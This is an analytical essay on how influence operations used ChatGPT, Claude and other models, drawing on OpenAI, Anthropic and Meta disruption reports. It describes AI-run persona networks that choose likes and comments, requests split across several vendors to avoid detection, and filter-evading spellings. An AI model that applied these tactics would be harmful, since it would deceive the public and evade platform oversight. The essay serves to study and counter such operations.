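"VAGue Focus" did much of its work out of public view. According to OpenAI's June 2025 report, the operators were probably in China and posed as journalists and consultants in Europe and Turkey to collect intelligence. They mostly used ChatGPT to write posts and biographies for accounts on X. They also used it to translate messages offering $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, and offers to buy classified documents. They had it polish a letter to a US senator about a nomination and asked it basic questions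 about hacking tools. OpenAI could not confirm that they had sent the letter or made any of the offers.

The public part of the operation consisted of nine X accounts and one website. One account had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014 under another name and had been silent for almost a decade, so the operators were probably using a stolen account. OpenAI rated the public activity at the low end of Category Two and wrote that it had too little evidence to assess the rest. The rating therefore covers only the less important part of the operation. A single classified document sold by an official could have done more damage than everything the nine accounts posted, without changing the rating of their posts.

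### Anthropic's influence-for-hire case

Eight days after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). The report describes a commercial operator that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, all outside the United States. The operator gave each persona its own political leanings and each client its own set of messages. The messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm that any state was involved.

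Claude kept the personas consistent across platforms, wrote their comments in the appropriate languages, wrote prompts for image generators, and judged the resulting images. It also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post from another account, according to the client's political aims.

Suppose a client wants the public to think well of an energy minister, and one of the personas is a retired engineer who worries about electricity prices. A journalist posts about a power cut. In an ordinary troll farm, a worker decides whether the engineer would respond and perhaps asks a chatbot for a reply. With the system that Anthropic found, the worker could also let Claude decide whether to respond. Claude might have the engineer like the post without commenting, then comment on a different post an hour later.

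This takes over work that is tedious for people and hard to do in bulk, because someone has to read what real users post and choose when to join in, for every persona, every day. Those choices also help make an account believable. Doppelganger's helper accounts on 9GAG engaged only with the campaign's own posts, and users spotted them quickly. An account that likes some strangers' posts, ignores most and occasionally comments looks much more like a person.

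It also leaves less evidence, because a like has no text for investigators to match to a model's output. Anthropic could see the decisions because the operator used Claude to make them. A researcher looking at X or Facebook would have seen only ordinary activity by accounts with plausible opinions.

Anthropic reported that the operation had engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts and that nothing it posted went viral. The first figure counts the accounts that the personas interacted with, so a persona could apparently add to it by liking a stranger's post. Anthropic did not report how many of those people replied, followed a persona or changed their minds. The figure averages a few hundred accounts for each of the 100 personas, which is a plausible number of acquaintances for an active user.

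Anthropic wrote that the operator wanted long-term engagement rather than to go viral, and mostly promoted moderate political views. Anthropic did not rate the operation on the Breakout Scale, but it would probably have been in Category Two, the same as High Five, even though hardly anyone responded to High Five's comments.

In October 2025, OpenAI linked the operation Anthropic had reported to the actor behind A2Z, which OpenAI had banned in June 2024. This makes the case more worrying, because the actor had found another supplier and may also have improved its methods. Neither company could have seen this from its own records alone. OpenAI had described A2Z using models to analyse posts and draft replies, but not to decide whether to like a post, share it or ignore it. If that ability was new, the ban had not stopped the operator from developing a more automated system with a competitor's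 model.

### Old methods, faster

OpenAI's interpretation of its cases hardly changed over this period. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks, including networks of hackers and scammers, and it wrote that they were repeatedly adding AI to existing workflows rather than building new ones around it.

The cases support this fairly well. Trolls replied to their own posts and pushed hashtags long before they had language models. The Spamouflage accounts that posted ChatGPT's comments in 2024 also posted clumsier English before and after, apparently written by people, so their operators had not switched over to AI. More elaborate uses of AI didn't necessarily bring an audience either. In 2025, Stop News had ChatGPT write video scripts and then, for every two sentences, a prompt apparently meant for another company's video generator. Its main X account had only 172 followers.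 One of its YouTube channels averaged about 5,100 views a video, with no sign that anyone had shared the videos.

These operations could already write more comments than people would read, but they lacked distribution. This is a strong explanation for the low ratings, and it counts against the simplest fear about AI propaganda, that easily generated text alone would overwhelm public debate.

It doesn't establish the broader claim that the models gave no new capability. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which announced the May report, OpenAI wrote that all five operations had produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their human operators could have managed alone. This is uplift even if few people read the text. OpenAI also wrote that A2Z showed that AI can increase an operator's capability. If five people can do work that once took fifty,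 clients who could never have paid for fifty can now hire a troll farm. OpenAI's 2023 framework had counted low cost as part of the danger, so it would be odd to dismiss speed and cost as mere convenience.

The reports contain little evidence that could settle how large the uplift was. OpenAI never published a comparison of an operation's results with and without the model, although it could have made one for Spamouflage, where the same accounts posted both AI-written and human-written comments, sometimes within days of each other. Counting the reactions to each kind would have provided some evidence, though the comparison would have been crude because the topics and timing also differed.

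OpenAI also published no estimates of the hours, staff or money that operators saved, though it sometimes had material that might have helped. Its June 2025 report described an operation, probably Chinese, called "Sneer Review", whose operators had used ChatGPT to draft a performance review of their campaign. The review set out timelines, target platforms and the routine work of maintaining accounts. Comparing it with similar documents from before operators used AI might have given a rough idea of the savings.

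Early bans make the evidence on reach harder to interpret. OpenAI disrupted Zero Zeno's work on the Indian elections less than 24 hours after it began, and thought Sneer Review was still at an early stage when it stepped in. Small audiences in such cases may be a success for enforcement, but they are weak evidence of how far the operations would have got with more time. The record also omits operations that OpenAI never noticed, whose operators may well have been more careful.

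OpenAI's models at the time scored Medium for persuasion, so influence operations using them could be expected to get roughly the weak results they did, with or without good investigators. At the end of 2025, the operations' low ratings were therefore as consistent with the models being only moderately persuasive as with the bans working. Nobody had yet seen how well account bans would work against operators using a model that scored High.

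## Meta's takedown reports and the view from the platforms

Meta's investigators seldom see the prompts, drafts and plans that OpenAI and Anthropic can read, but they can learn much more about an operation's audience. Many operations look for an audience on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, so its investigators can find out who controls a Page and how many people follow it.

### What a platform sees and misses

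Because Meta runs the service, its investigators can trace which accounts manage a Page, how those accounts connect to the internet, and what they spend on ads and in which currency. For example, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that aimed mainly at France but paid for some of its ads in Guatemalan quetzales. Investigators can also recognise operators who come back. In Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), they linked a Chinese network to two others Meta had reported in 2022 and 2024. When Meta removes a Page, the operator also loses the followers gathered there, which doesn't happen when OpenAI bans a ChatGPT account.

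A case in Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) shows a limit on what a platform can see. Freelance social media managers in several African countries ran Pages that posed as local news outlets, promoting Russia and attacking France and the United States. They ran the same or nearly the same ads, often within two days of one another, and disguised the same words to get past filters ("4ng0la", for instance). Meta inferred that someone, probably in Russia, was sending them all instructions through channels outside its platform. Meta did not have those instructions, but an AI company might have had them if the sender had used its model to write them.

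But a developer can also miss an operation. Meta pointed out that operators often use several companies' models, which makes each request harder to recognise as part of a hostile operation. Suppose an operator asks one model for a list of journalists, another for an invented person's biography and a third for a friendly email. None of the three developers has much reason to worry. Once an account in the invented person's name starts posting alongside 40 others from the same internet addresses, Meta has a much better chance of noticing.

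### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Meta removes these networks for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. In May 2025 it defined this as coordinated efforts "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts central to the operation. Its 2026 definition is a little simpler and covers networks of accounts, Pages and other assets that work together to mislead people using false identities. Meta states on its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy page that it applies these rules regardless of content or ideology.

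Suppose 50 members of a residents' association agree to post the same complaint that a bridge is unsafe, under their own names. They are coordinating, but the rule doesn't apply because they aren't hiding who they are. If a construction firm invents 50 residents to post the complaint, Meta can remove all the fake accounts. In both cases, it doesn't matter whether the bridge is actually unsafe.

A rule about false content would miss much of this activity because operators often promote true material. One Russian network in the August 2026 report tried to help a party in Armenia's parliamentary election partly by boosting real news articles that suited its aims. With a rule about conduct, Meta also doesn't have to decide whose politics are acceptable. It has removed many pro-Russian networks, one that argued for supporting Ukraine's military, and a domestic operation that it attributed to the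 Pakistani military's public relations wing.

Generative AI strengthens the case for this approach. A language model can remove the bad grammar that used to give foreign operators away, but it doesn't hide that one person controls 200 accounts.

The rule is weaker against operators who hire real people. Most of the freelancers in the African network used authentic accounts, and Meta generally had no evidence that they knew who was ultimately paying. Meta removed them because they evaded its checks on political ads and used fake accounts to return after earlier removals. If they had declared their ads and used only their real names, Meta would have had a much weaker case for removing them.

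The rule also lets Meta remove a network whether or not it persuades anyone. Investigators therefore don't need to measure persuasive effect, and the reports contain no estimates of it.

### A network in Romania

In the first quarter of 2025, Meta took action against 658 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages and two Instagram accounts that originated in Romania and targeted Romanians. The accounts posed as locals interested in sport, travel or local news. Many of the invented people also had profiles on YouTube, X and TikTok, probably so that anyone who looked them up would find them on more than one site. The operators hid their location behind proxy servers. They used the fake accounts to manage the Pages, send people to outside websites, and comment on posts by politicians and news organisations. The topics they covered included Romania's elections.

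Most of the comments got no response from real users. About 18,300 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and around 40 followed the Instagram accounts. Meta wrote that it removed the network before it could build an audience among authentic communities. Meta did not name the people responsible or mention any use of AI.

However, the network had also spent about $177,000 on ads, mostly in US dollars. This is almost $10 for every follower, and people can see an ad without becoming followers. If a thousand ad views cost $5, the money would have bought about 35 million views in a country of some 19 million people. The true figure could be much higher or lower, and many people would have seen the ads repeatedly. Meta must know roughly how often it showed the ads, because it charged for them, but it did not publish the number. Without it, readers can't tell whether the network failed to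 find an audience or bought one that didn't follow it.

Other networks had quite different profiles:

| Network and date of Meta's report | Accounts removed | Pages removed | Followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian, May 2025 | 660 | 14 | 18,300 on Pages; 40 on Instagram | $177,000 |
| African freelancers, December 2025 | 67 | 70 | 621,400 on Pages | $107,300 |
| French and Spanish, August 2026 | 14 | 24 | 184,200 on Pages; 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 |
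| Israeli for-hire, August 2026 | 1,259 | 4 | 32,500 on Pages; 248,000 on Instagram | $100 |

The Romanian network had about ten times as many accounts as the African one but only 3% as many Page followers. The number of accounts removed is therefore a poor guide to reach, though it often makes a takedown sound impressive. The network from France and Spain used ads more cleverly. Its operators, probably freelancers working for Russians, advertised patriotic material with no obvious politics to build an audience, then showed that audience political posts for free.

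Follower counts can mislead too, as they did for the supposed youth organisation in Ghana. In the May 2025 report, Meta listed an Iranian network with 44,000 Page followers and 63,000 Instagram followers, but said that it too had built no authentic audience. Both can be true if most of the followers were fake or never paid attention. Meta has the data to show this but did not publish it.

### What Meta has reported about AI

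Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that the feared wave of AI deception had not arrived in any significant way. He reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during that year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Britain and the European Union.

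The figure came from ratings by Meta's outside fact-checking partners, as Axios reported in *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). Of every 1,000 items they rated as misinformation, fewer than ten were AI content on those subjects. This is reasonable evidence that deepfakes did not dominate the false stories that fact-checkers chose to examine, but it has little bearing on covert influence operations, which often post opinions or short comments that no fact-checker would rate. Few if any of the High Five campaign's comments praising President Marcos would have been counted.

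For covert operations, Clegg relied on Meta's own investigators, who had removed around 20 new operations in 2024 and found that AI had brought the operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". He did not quantify those gains. Clegg also reported that in the month before election day, Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates and President Biden. Most of those requests may have been jokes, but the generator's safeguard blocked them before they produced anything for investigators to find.

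By December 2025, many of the hostile networks Meta disrupted were at least testing AI. Meta wrote that AI had not made them much better at evading detection, and that greater efficiency had not made their operations more successful. In August 2026, it said every covert network in its latest report had used generative AI in some form, which it called a meaningful change from a year earlier.

The Israeli for-hire network was one of the more advanced operations. Its operators connected fake accounts to an AI company's API to generate comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. The comments were meant to make the network's main accounts look popular so that more real people would see them. The main accounts had large followings and the operators spent almost nothing on ads, which makes this a better candidate for real uplift than most of OpenAI's early cases. But Meta did not report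 how many of the followers were real or how many came because of the comments.

In August 2026, Meta judged that, overall, detection based on behaviour still works against operations that use AI. Its evidence was that investigators had found the networks in the report through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. This is good evidence that AI doesn't make an operation undetectable, but Meta's record, like OpenAI's, omits the operations that its investigators never noticed.

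### Fewer reports, with longer delays

Meta has been reporting on influence operations since 2017, and by October 2019 it was removing more than 50 networks a year, according to *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019). Meta's list of its publications shows mostly monthly reports in 2020 and 2021 and quarterly ones from 2022. The quarterly series ended in May 2025. Meta announced a change of format that August, and in December it moved to two reports a year, which it said would allow deeper analysis.

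Since the start of 2025, Meta has published five reports, in February, May and December 2025 and in March and August 2026. Because of the longer gaps, anyone relying on the public record might not have learned until December about a network that Meta removed in April 2025. The influence cases in Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in March, were all from the last quarter of 2025.

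The August 2026 report mainly covers actions from the first half of the year, so it leaves out the final months before the American midterms in November. It now covers scams, terrorist groups, commercial spyware and the misuse of Meta's own AI as well as influence operations. Meta published a breakdown of suspicious prompts to its chatbot, but only for hacking. A similar analysis of political prompts would be valuable, because Meta is one of the few companies that could trace a piece of propaganda from the chatbot request to the people who see it.

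Unlike OpenAI, Meta aims to include every covert network it disrupts in its influence section, and it gives running totals. By August 2026 it had traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China, up from 39, 31 and 11 at the end of 2024. The section also describes new campaigns by the Russian operators behind Doppelganger, including one aimed at Hungary before its election. Meta wrote that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them" when summarizing its work across all the threats in the report.

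In another of the August cases, the operators apparently tried to measure whether they were persuading people. ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state, worked with a Russian public relations firm to improve the image of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president, among Americans. They planted flattering articles on news sites that accept payment and advertised real Reuters and Politico stories about him. At the same time, they circulated surveys asking Americans what they thought of him. Meta published no survey results, but if the operators surveyed people before and after the campaign, they may know more than Meta does about whether it worked.

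### How leads pass between companies

Google and Microsoft also publish on influence operations, but in different forms. Google's quarterly bulletins in 2024 and 2025 mostly listed the YouTube channels and other accounts it had closed, with a line or two on each campaign's language and message. They are useful for counting removals but contain little information about audience. Microsoft's reports read more like intelligence assessments, tracking state-linked groups across the internet with less emphasis on removals from Microsoft's own services.

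A company that receives a lead from another looks for matching activity in its own records and decides for itself whether to remove anything. Meta found the Iranian network described in its May 2025 report after Google analysts shared information about part of it. Meta then connected the network to activity that Microsoft and OpenAI had both reported in August 2024. OpenAI's No Bell investigation began with a lead from Meta, and Meta found a Russian false front called the International Burke Institute through a lead from OpenAI. The institute's Facebook Pages had only about 200 followers.

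Leads also come from governments and researchers. Meta's work on the African freelancers drew on a report by the French agency VIGINUM. In return, Meta uses GitHub, a public code-sharing site, to publish technical details of the networks it removes, and it gives vetted researchers access to an archive of the networks' posts.

Recipients of Meta's leads don't have to act on them. By the end of 2024, Meta had published more than 6,000 web domains used by Doppelganger and blocked people from sharing them on its apps. Clegg wrote that the operators quickly replaced many of the domains and that many of their brands remained active on X and Telegram. Meta's reports credit individual leads but don't include how many Meta sends or how often recipients remove something, so outsiders can't judge how well this sharing works overall.

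### Less help from Washington

Unlike companies, governments can gather intelligence abroad, seize domains and prosecute people. They can also warn the public when a platform would prefer to stay quiet. In 2024, American intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign operations that were experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed tips to social media companies.

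Three weeks before the 2026 midterms, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening. His evidence is what his sources told him, and there is no public count of warnings sent or missed to check it against. But his account is consistent with the loss of the task force, and the reported decline came as AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread.

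It also leaves the public more dependent on what companies choose to publish. The Brennan Center analysis *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) drew on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors, which the center said offer "a glimpse" of foreign tactics. Such reports may be enough to understand a trend, but a state election official who has to respond to a false story the same day needs direct communication.

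On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably made with AI and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, written by Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center. Google and Microsoft both employ people to track such operations, but even within one company, a warning helps only if it reaches the team that runs the chatbot.

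## Operation Fish Food: identical AI text, very different audiences

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a case that comes unusually close to an experiment on what gives propaganda an audience. A user generated a batch of tweets in ChatGPT with one model and one prompt, and different accounts posted them on X. The wording varied only a little, but the most popular tweet had thousands of times as many views as the least popular.

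### One prompt, six accounts

The user belonged to a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI linked to Rybar, a blog that supports Russia's war in Ukraine and has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* reports that Mikhail Zvinchuk, a former press officer at Russia's defence ministry, founded Rybar with an associate. Independent Russian media have reported that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, helped finance it. OpenAI called the case "Fish Food" because "Rybar" is Russian for "fisherman".

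Some of the group's text appeared openly under Rybar's name in Russian, English and Spanish. The main user also had ChatGPT write batches of short English comments, and OpenAI found exact matches on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. Four Telegram channels each posted a comment from one batch, and two of them quoted the other two. Their subscribers would have seen channels reacting to one another, although one person had requested all four comments together. OpenAI could not establish how the text reached these accounts, which sometimes also posted material that its models had not written.

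The tweets are the most informative batch. One prompt produced seven of them, and OpenAI found six on six different X accounts.

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 | About 2,600 |
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 | About 730 |
| Views per follower | About 0.25 | About 0.07 | About 3.6 |

If views had risen in proportion to followers, the larger account would have got about 41,000. It got more than three times that, so follower count explains most of the gap but not all. The rest could have come from X's recommendations, the time of day, the share of followers who were real and active, or the wording of the tweet.

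OpenAI concluded that each account's following was more likely to explain its view count than the use of AI to write the text. This is reasonable, and another case in the same report supports it. A scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to promote a fake dating agency to Indonesian men, and OpenAI thought targeted social media ads had done much to bring in victims.

The tweets are also better evidence than the low ratings of 2024 and 2025 that good distribution matters a great deal and that fluent AI text does not supply it. Those earlier operations might have failed because their writing was clumsy or their subjects were dull. In this case, an account with 827 followers had little success with text very similar to what another account showed to a large audience.

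### Limits of the comparison

Nobody assigned the tweets to the accounts at random. The operator may have saved the best one for the largest account, or that account may have grown large because its owner knows when to post and what followers like. The two tweets are also the extremes of a set of six, so the gap between them is wider than it would be for a typical pair. A proper test would randomly assign many tweets to many accounts and measure whether views depended on the text or the account.

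OpenAI could have used public data to partly test whether AI text attracts more or fewer views than human text. The accounts also posted material from other sources, so it could have compared the ChatGPT tweets with each account's usual posts, which would have held the number of followers roughly constant. Without that comparison, the case contains no evidence either way, because ChatGPT wrote all six tweets.

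The quality of the text hardly varied either, so it can't explain the differences in audience. For the same reason, readers can't tell from the tweets what a much more persuasive model would have achieved. OpenAI had by then stopped rating its models for persuasion, so readers also can't compare the results with a persuasion score.

View counts also don't show that anyone changed their mind. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, argues that the only rigorous way to assess influence is to measure how behaviour changed compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. OpenAI had view counts for Fish Food but no such comparison.

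A tweet's total effect depends on how many people see it and how much it changes each of them. If a tweet changes the mind of one viewer in 10,000, it would change 15 minds with 150,000 views and almost certainly none with 57. If a new model made the tweet ten times as persuasive, it would change 150 minds in the larger audience and probably still none in the smaller one.

Operations with hardly any readers are a poor guide to how dangerous a more persuasive model would be. Even if distribution limits most campaigns, persuasive ability could still matter for Rybar, which already has a large audience.

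More persuasive text might also get more shares, which would widen its audience somewhat. And a model that messages people one at a time doesn't need followers.

### Planted articles with hardly any followers

An operation can also reach an audience through a news outlet. Trolling Stone and No Bell, which appeared in the same report as Fish Food, both did this after failing to attract many people on social media.

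Trolling Stone's Facebook Pages, which promoted the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, dated only from mid-October 2025. On 26 October, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT edit an article disputing Rolling Stone's coverage of Rudnev. Several news sites published it the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Fake accounts then cited it in comments attacking the magazine, so a reader who checked would have found what looked like independent reporting. Two of the fake accounts complained about the coverage under an Instagram post about a musician, and one got the reply "eh????".

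No Bell took its name from an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. One of its Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. The operation did far better with news sites, where many of its articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. His photograph matched a law student's profile on a Russian networking site.

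Code for Africa, an organisation that investigates disinformation, then traced where the articles had been published. *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026) reported its findings in Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper that had itself published Godsin. The investigators confirmed 42 of the articles, which had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Forty-five of those appearances were on platforms associated with one South African company, Independent Media. MSN, Microsoft's news portal, had carried at least nine, all supplied by Independent Media through a partner programme. Much of No Bell's distribution therefore depended on a single publisher.

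One article, which claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa, spread further. Two of Independent Media's Sunday newspapers printed it in September 2025. The Sunday Independent retracted it about a week later, but a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had made a video repeating the claim, and the video spread to a large Nigerian forum. This is much better evidence of breakout than a submitted article being published on a website, though Vanguard gave no viewing figures for the video. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT wrote the article, since OpenAI did not match every Godsin piece to the user's prompts.

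The investigation got published articles taken down, which banning a ChatGPT account could not have done. Vanguard removed its Godsin articles after Code for Africa contacted it. The South African removed one that it had labelled as partner content and promised tighter control over paid material. Meta had already removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages, according to Code for Africa, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same network.

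### Why the largest audience got the lowest rating

| Operation | Audience on social media | News outlets | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | 1.4 million subscribers on Rybar's main channel; over 150,000 views for one tweet | OpenAI saw no pickup by mainstream outlets | Top of Three |
| Trolling Stone | Typically a few hundred followers per Page | Some regional outlets in Argentina | Low Four |
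| No Bell | About 3,000 followers on one Page; almost none on three others | At least 27 websites in Africa | Low Four |

The order looks odd because the Breakout Scale measures how content spreads, not how many people see it. Rybar could gain another million subscribers and stay in Category Three, while one newspaper article could move a much smaller operation into Category Four.

There is a good reason to rate No Bell higher even though far fewer people followed its Pages. Many of Rybar's subscribers presumably support the war already, whereas someone reading a South African Sunday newspaper may have no firm view about it. Nimmo used a similar case as an example of content that had stayed within one community: in 2017, a Saudi royal adviser promoted hashtags against Qatar that drew heavy traffic on Twitter, but mostly from people who already supported the Saudi government.

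The case for Trolling Stone's rating is weaker. Nimmo's paper counts a move into traditional media only when content appears in an outlet's main form of publication, such as a printed newspaper or a television broadcast. The Orania article qualifies because newspapers printed it. For Trolling Stone, OpenAI cited only news websites. Counting news websites makes sense when many local outlets exist only online, but it makes Category Four easier to reach.

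Fish Food's rating is uncertain too, because OpenAI didn't know who controlled the accounts that posted the text. If the accounts were independent and chose to repeat Rybar's material, the operation had spread to new communities. If Rybar ran or paid them, the six tweets were only places where it had planted its content. The view counts would be the same either way, but the second case would be weaker evidence for a Three.

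### What operators pay for

The main Fish Food user also asked ChatGPT for help with business plans. The user asked it to translate a list of services Rybar could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts, an "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other conversations discussed a campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, elections in Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

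OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these plans, and a proposed budget doesn't show that anyone paid it. The requests are still valuable evidence of what the user wanted from the model. Translating and editing a proposal is useful, but a capable assistant could do it, so the uplift was probably modest. A persuasion test would not have measured this help. Investigators learned about the plans only by reading the prompts, which is an advantage of disruption reports over a threshold.

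Nearly every service on the list is a way of getting content to people. Leaked records from another Russian network, known as the Company, show what this can cost. Russia's foreign intelligence service supervises the Company, which often spent more than $300,000 a month on getting articles published, according to *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026). The records list payments of up to $600 for coverage in Benin and $2,500 in Argentina. The journalism group Forbidden Stories separately investigated the same records and reported that the Company had spent about $280,000 on roughly 250 articles in Argentina, or about $1,100 each. It also found that South African influencers received an average of $150 for each post attacking a political party.

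These figures are uncertain. All 15 Argentine outlets the journalists interviewed denied taking money from Russian agents, and the Company's staff may have inflated prices in reports to their superiors. The records also exaggerate the network's successes, so high spending does not prove influence.

Writing costs much less. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) cites invoices from the same network's coordinator in the Central African Republic. The ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost a little over €20 a month each, so the price of one Argentine article would have paid for both for about two years. OpenAI told the investigators that the linked accounts had mostly been used to translate and summarise press coverage and to do research. The invoices cover only one person's subscriptions, but even a hundred such users would cost far less than the articles.

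Human writing was already cheap in some of these countries, so a language model mainly cuts a small cost. A journalist in the Central African Republic told Forbidden Stories of earning $50 an article for pro-Russian work, according to Peruchon and colleagues.

Text can still affect how much distribution costs. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist, presumably because an editor had to accept an article before anyone could read it. A model better at persuading editors might get more articles published for less money.

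If distribution is the main constraint, though, the case for relying on account bans is also weaker, because a ban removes access to the model, which is the cheapest part of an operation to replace. Fish Food's operators could replace ChatGPT with another model for about €20 a month, and the X account that brought in most of their views would still have more than 600,000 followers.

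## Campaigns that an account ban did not stop

OpenAI's February 2026 report also described a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead. It was part of a much larger programme with hundreds of staff and, according to the user, AI models running on local computers. OpenAI banned the user's account, but the operators had run the campaign without OpenAI's models.

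### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user already had a six-part outline. Operators would post and boost negative comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings, and use fake accounts to stir up complaints about the cost of living. They would pose as foreign residents and email Japanese politicians to object to her stance on immigration. They would direct public anger at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China, and spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

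ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. It also mentioned hashtags the operation had launched, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont", a phrase rare enough for OpenAI's investigators to search for.

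The hashtag appeared in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. The posts began in late October and carried memes about tariffs and Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. In November, a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions for the same video. None of this material seems to have come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators were probably using someone else's image generator.

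Hardly anyone saw the campaign. By 28 November, no version of the YouTube video had more than four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically got no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI did not rate the campaign on the Breakout Scale. The user said the platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI's search probably missed some posts. If that is true, the platforms did more to limit this campaign than OpenAI did.

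### "Cyber special operations"

The user called the wider programme "cyber special operations" and asked ChatGPT to edit periodic progress reports. According to one, 300 operators worked on the programme in the user's province alone, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China. The programme supposedly ran thousands of accounts across Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user referred to over 100 tactics, many meant to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party rather than to change anyone's opinion.

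The user may have exaggerated, so OpenAI looked for public traces of these activities. It found some for several of the claims.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators built a website that exposed personal information about more than 20 dissidents | A site whose logo had the same unusual name, "pro-Japan exhibition hall" |
| They spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone | An X account posing as Jie's funeral committee, which posted an obituary in August 2023 |
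| They got the dissident Hui Bo's X account restricted by filing thousands of false reports | X had restricted the account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm why |
| They created fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names before the dissidents could join | Five accounts resembling Hui Bo's, all created on the same day in December 2024 |
| Teams in the province experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | No independent confirmation |

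The website connects the programme to the pro-Beijing network Spamouflage. OpenAI had already linked the two in May 2024, and Meta had attributed the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023. OpenAI also found an X account that connected the Takaichi campaign to older harassment. The account posted the anti-Takaichi hashtag in November 2025. Its only earlier activity was in January, when it insulted the well-known dissident Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders.

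The programme's public posts appear to have done badly, judging by its own figures. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had posted more than 50,000 times on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 posts (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the unit's own accounts. This claim is more credible than most of the others because the user had little reason to understate the unit's success.

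But engagement is a poor measure of harassment. The operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to Hui Bo's tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and reported his answers as violations of X's rules. If this worked, it made a critic harder to find without persuading any readers. The user also described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and others who forged documents from a US county court to try to get an account taken down. According to the user, some dissidents posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI could not verify most of this, and Hui and Teacher Li were both still active on X at the end of November.

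### What refusals, bans and release gates could reach

Bloomberg Law (2026) headlined its report on the case *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*. The refusal kept ChatGPT from contributing to the plan but had no visible effect on the campaign. The user had already worked out what to do, and within about two weeks the operators were doing most of it. They may have lost some time, or used a worse plan than ChatGPT would have helped them write, but there is no evidence of either.

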